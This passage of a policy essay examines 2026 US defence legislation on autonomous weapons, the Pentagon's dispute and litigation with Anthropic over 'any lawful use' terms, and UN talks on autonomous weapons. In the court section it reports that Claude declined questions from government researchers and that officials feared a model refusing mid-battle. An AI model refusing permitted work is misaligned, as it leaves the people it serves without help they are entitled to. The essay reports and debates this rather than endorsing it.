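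The requirement for a way to intervene could have the largest effect, because the 2023 directive allows weapons that nobody can stop after launch. On a strict reading, the requirement would outlaw the loitering munition's ten-minute search in the valley, and probably Horowitz's air-to-air missile too. On a looser reading, the timer that disarms the munition counts as a way of ending the attack. The Pentagon's lawyers would presumably prefer the looser reading, and it is hard to see who could take them to court over it. If senators want a person to be able to stop every weapon, they should require the means of stopping it to work under jamming. If they don't want that, they should say so, because an ambiguous rule would leave the decision to the Pentagon, which the rule is meant to restrain.

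The records would help investigators. If the rule covers software like Maven as well as weapons, it could have preserved what staff saw before the strike on Minab. It is less clear what "logic" means for a neural network. Engineers can save the picture, the software version and the score the software gave each object, but these records won't always explain why a trailer scored like a launcher.

Putting "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law wouldn't clarify the phrase. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't describe what such judgment would look like.

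### The nuclear-launch rule

The draft most firmly prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought the same rule in 2023. The rule would change little at first, since the United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle in 2024. But putting the American policy into law would keep a later president from quietly dropping it, because repeal would require Congress.

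The Senate's rule covers only the last step. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. People made all the decisions that night, and the danger came from the system's false report. A president with ten minutes to decide would comply with the rule even if he or she relied on an AI's summary of the attack and its list of suggested targets.

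The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. That ban wouldn't have covered warning systems either, and banning AI in those systems might do harm, because good software could catch false alarms that people miss. American practice is to look for confirmation of an attack from both satellites and radar. A law requiring independent confirmation, whatever software is involved, would probably protect better against a false alarm like the one in 1983 than a wider ban on AI would.

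### The House version, and where the bill stands

The House of Representatives' bill leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update Directive 3000.09 itself and consider many of the same issues, but it gives less detail about what the updated directive should contain. It would also set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation. The committee that wrote the bill added a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

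The House passed its bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate motion to begin debate had failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60. Democrats opposed the motion over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, but their votes also delayed the AI safeguards, most of which their party had written.

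The act had apparently not become law by early December. Congress often finishes it in the last weeks of the year, when a small group of negotiators merges the House and Senate versions, largely in private. The negotiators could keep the Senate's rules, replace them with the House's instruction to update the directive, or drop both.

The best argument for legislating is that a directive is a weak check on a defence secretary, who can rewrite it at any time. NSPM-11 now requires a review every year. Elected legislators also have a better claim than anyone at the Pentagon to settle questions of values, such as how much risk to strangers the country should accept to protect its own troops.

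The usual objection is that the technology will change faster than the law, and Senator Rounds added that policy has to take account of what adversaries are bringing to battle. This is a good reason not to write test methods into a statute, but a weak argument against requiring records and incident reports, which will be useful however the software works. A sensible compromise would adopt the Senate's requirements for records and incident reports and leave the technical criteria to the Pentagon, as the House prefers.

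A more serious problem is that the Pentagon can withhold the staff and money needed to carry out a law it doesn't like. Hegseth cut the staff who work on reducing civilian harm even though Congress had written their central office into law, and the first annual report on autonomous weapons that Congress ordered still did not appear to be public. A rule in the defence act will probably need its own budget, its own staff and a penalty for ignoring it, such as the limits on officials' travel that the Senate bill already uses elsewhere (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*).

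### "Any lawful use"

Companies can limit a weapon before the Pentagon buys it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military put Claude on classified systems and reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

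On January 9 Hegseth ordered a new policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States, and talks collapsed.

On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, although the Pentagon could have simply ended the contract. The designation barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Officials normally use that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, far more than the contract was worth, though no court has tested that figure. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

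Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results, which Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27 | September 25 |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may compromise a system | "Any person" who may do so |
| Ruling | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
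| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish the company for speaking out | Because the company refused a contract term |
| Effect | Permanently blocks one designation | Leaves the other in force |

The appeals court relied partly on two incidents. Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and the company had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law doesn't require bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require bad intent.

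Some of that evidence looks weak. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also accepted that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but called the omission harmless.

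On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 18 the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to take this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). By early December the court did not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case, so the designation still stood.

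### Whether a supplier should have a say

The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the commanders who answer to them must decide how to fight, within the law. An official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Anthropic's executives are unelected, can't see most of the intelligence behind an operation and won't face a court-martial if it fails. A commander also can't base a plan on a tool whose maker may object partway through the operation.

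Anthropic argued that today's AI models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that supplying them for this would endanger both troops and civilians. It didn't rule out such weapons forever. On surveillance, it argued that the law doesn't yet account for what AI can do. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore allow much of what the company was worried about.

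Neither US policy nor any treaty the country has joined bans autonomous weapons that target people, so "any lawful use" leaves decisions about them to the Pentagon's own reviews.

Some retired senior officers took Anthropic's side. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force lieutenant general, led Maven in 2018 when Google's employees protested against the company's work on it. He said in February that he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google, that Anthropic's two limits were reasonable, and that language models weren't ready for fully autonomous weapons. In March a group of former service secretaries and retired officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case, arguing that Hegseth's action threatened the rule of law on which the military depends. Serving officers can't say such things freely, so nobody knows how many agree. Language models have also improved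 a great deal since Shanahan judged their reliability, so anyone relying on his judgment now would need newer tests.

The two sides disagree about what the company refused. On November 20 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If so, the limits went well beyond the two exceptions. But Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day of the war with Iran, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on battlefield management.

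The Pentagon is right that it should make the final decisions about how it fights. A company that disagrees with those decisions can decline to sell, and the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. Neither point justifies barring the company from other contractors' work. The fear that a model will refuse in the middle of a battle is legitimate, but testers can look for refusals just as they look for wrongful attacks, and the Pentagon can reject a model that refuses too often.

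If the engineers who built a system warn that it isn't reliable enough to pick targets, that warning is also evidence, and officials at senior review should want to read it before they sign. The appeals court's ruling may discourage such warnings. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its stated needs. A drone maker whose software won't attack within a kilometre of a hospital, for example, might worry that the government would treat this safety feature as a supply chain risk.

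Limits set by suppliers are unreliable over the long term, though. Google let its Maven contract lapse after the protests, and other companies took over the work. In 2025 it also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company's limit lasts only while its managers want it and competitors don't supply what the company refuses to. Anthropic's managers have also had to answer to public shareholders since November 19.

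### The text on the table in Geneva

The main talks on international rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. A group of government experts spent 30 days over three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted them in September 2026. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

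An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes these weapons as combinations of arms and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That is close to the Pentagon's definition, but the adopted version depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers or users intend. The chair said this for the record before the group adopted the text, according to a United Nations transcript. If the loitering munition had search software that the army planned never to use, it might not need senior review in Washington, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text.

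The chair interpreted "specific group of targets" much as the Pentagon does, to include a formation that the attackers themselves have identified but not a general class of targets.

For a commander, the text would mean roughly the following:

- People must exercise control and judgment over the weapon so that attacks comply with the law of war.
- They must be able to understand how it will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.
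- Forces may not use a weapon that can't comply with the law, and lawyers must review it.
- Commanders and states remain responsible for what it does.

The brigade commander in the valley would have met most of these requirements with the limits on area, time and number. The requirement to understand how the weapon behaves in different circumstances would have been harder to meet, because nobody in the brigade knew how it would respond to a covered trailer.

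Turkey, which joined the consensus, said that the text created no new legal duties, that control need not be constant or direct, and that a weapon may act by itself within mission limits a person has authorised. Under that reading, the ten-minute search was acceptable. Austria, which supports a treaty, thought the text fell well short. Its delegate complained that a few countries had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

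Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the countries that weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It isn't clear who objected to which words. But "reliable" and "traceable" are two of the Pentagon's five principles for AI, so Washington presumably thinks it can meet them. It may not want other countries to hold it to them. The Lieber Institute describes the American position as a refusal to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

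ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out two additions the Red Cross wanted. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The other would have restricted autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. That would have ruled out autonomous attacks on objects such as a bus, which is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers and may be full of commuters later the same day.

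The second addition would be a real constraint that a commander could apply. It would allow the munition to hunt tanks in the valley and the Harpy to hunt military radars, but forbid sending a drone to find propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, even if the gas station had been fuelling army trucks that week. Forces also couldn't use autonomous weapons against bridges or warehouses that an enemy had put to military use, but those rarely move, so a person usually has time to choose them as targets.

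### The November conference

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners saw the one that opened on November 16 as their best chance of a treaty. The campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules.

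The level of support for binding rules depends on what one counts. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of them. In October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called for an instrument. But by September only 70 members of the convention had backed negotiations based on the experts' text. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) puts the number a year earlier at 42. The 70 were a majority of the members, but a majority is not enough under a consensus rule.

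Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats cited in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (WGCU, 2026) had listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. But by the end of the talks, France was proposing a document that was only partly binding, and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

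The negotiators announced a compromise under which experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair, because the members have never before agreed to write an instrument on these weapons, but any of them can still block it in 2028. The compromise doesn't require commanders to change anything before then.

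### A summit without the great powers

Governments also hold summits on responsible military AI, which produce declarations instead of treaties. The third took place in February 2026 in A Coruña, Spain. Its declaration set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries that attended endorsed it. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine did, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024.

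The declaration isn't binding, and the Pentagon already has rules on most of these subjects, so endorsing it would have required little change from Washington. The refusal is therefore a bad sign for a treaty. For the countries that did sign, the most useful part may be the promise to share information about national oversight, because allies need that information to judge one another's systems.

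### Whether a treaty could work

Supporters argue that a treaty would give everyone the same minimum standard. Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches". Differing national rules are already a problem when American and British officers work in the same headquarters. A treaty would also reassure a country that its restraint won't give its rivals an advantage, provided they join and comply.

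Russia replies that existing law already covers these weapons and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Arkin makes a serious version of this argument, but it seems at odds with the Zaporizhzhia strike.

Compliance is the harder problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the difference between a semi-autonomous drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting that a soldier can change in the field. Evidence is easier to get after an attack. For example, the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna to link it to an operator. Investigators could use such evidence to expose a pattern of violations, though they would struggle to prove an individual violation if the drone had a working radio.

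Countries that lose patience with Russia's veto could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined the resulting Ottawa Treaty, but over time it stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. So a treaty can influence countries that don't join it. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, agreed by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, is a less helpful precedent because few armies depended on those lasers, whereas many already depend on drones.

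The landmine treaty has also weakened lately. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced that they would leave it because they thought they might need mines against Russia. They had accepted the humanitarian case for banning mines for years, but abandoned the ban when they felt threatened. A broad ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure much sooner. A narrow ban, on weapons that seek out and attack people or civilian objects, would require armies to give up less of what they expect to need.
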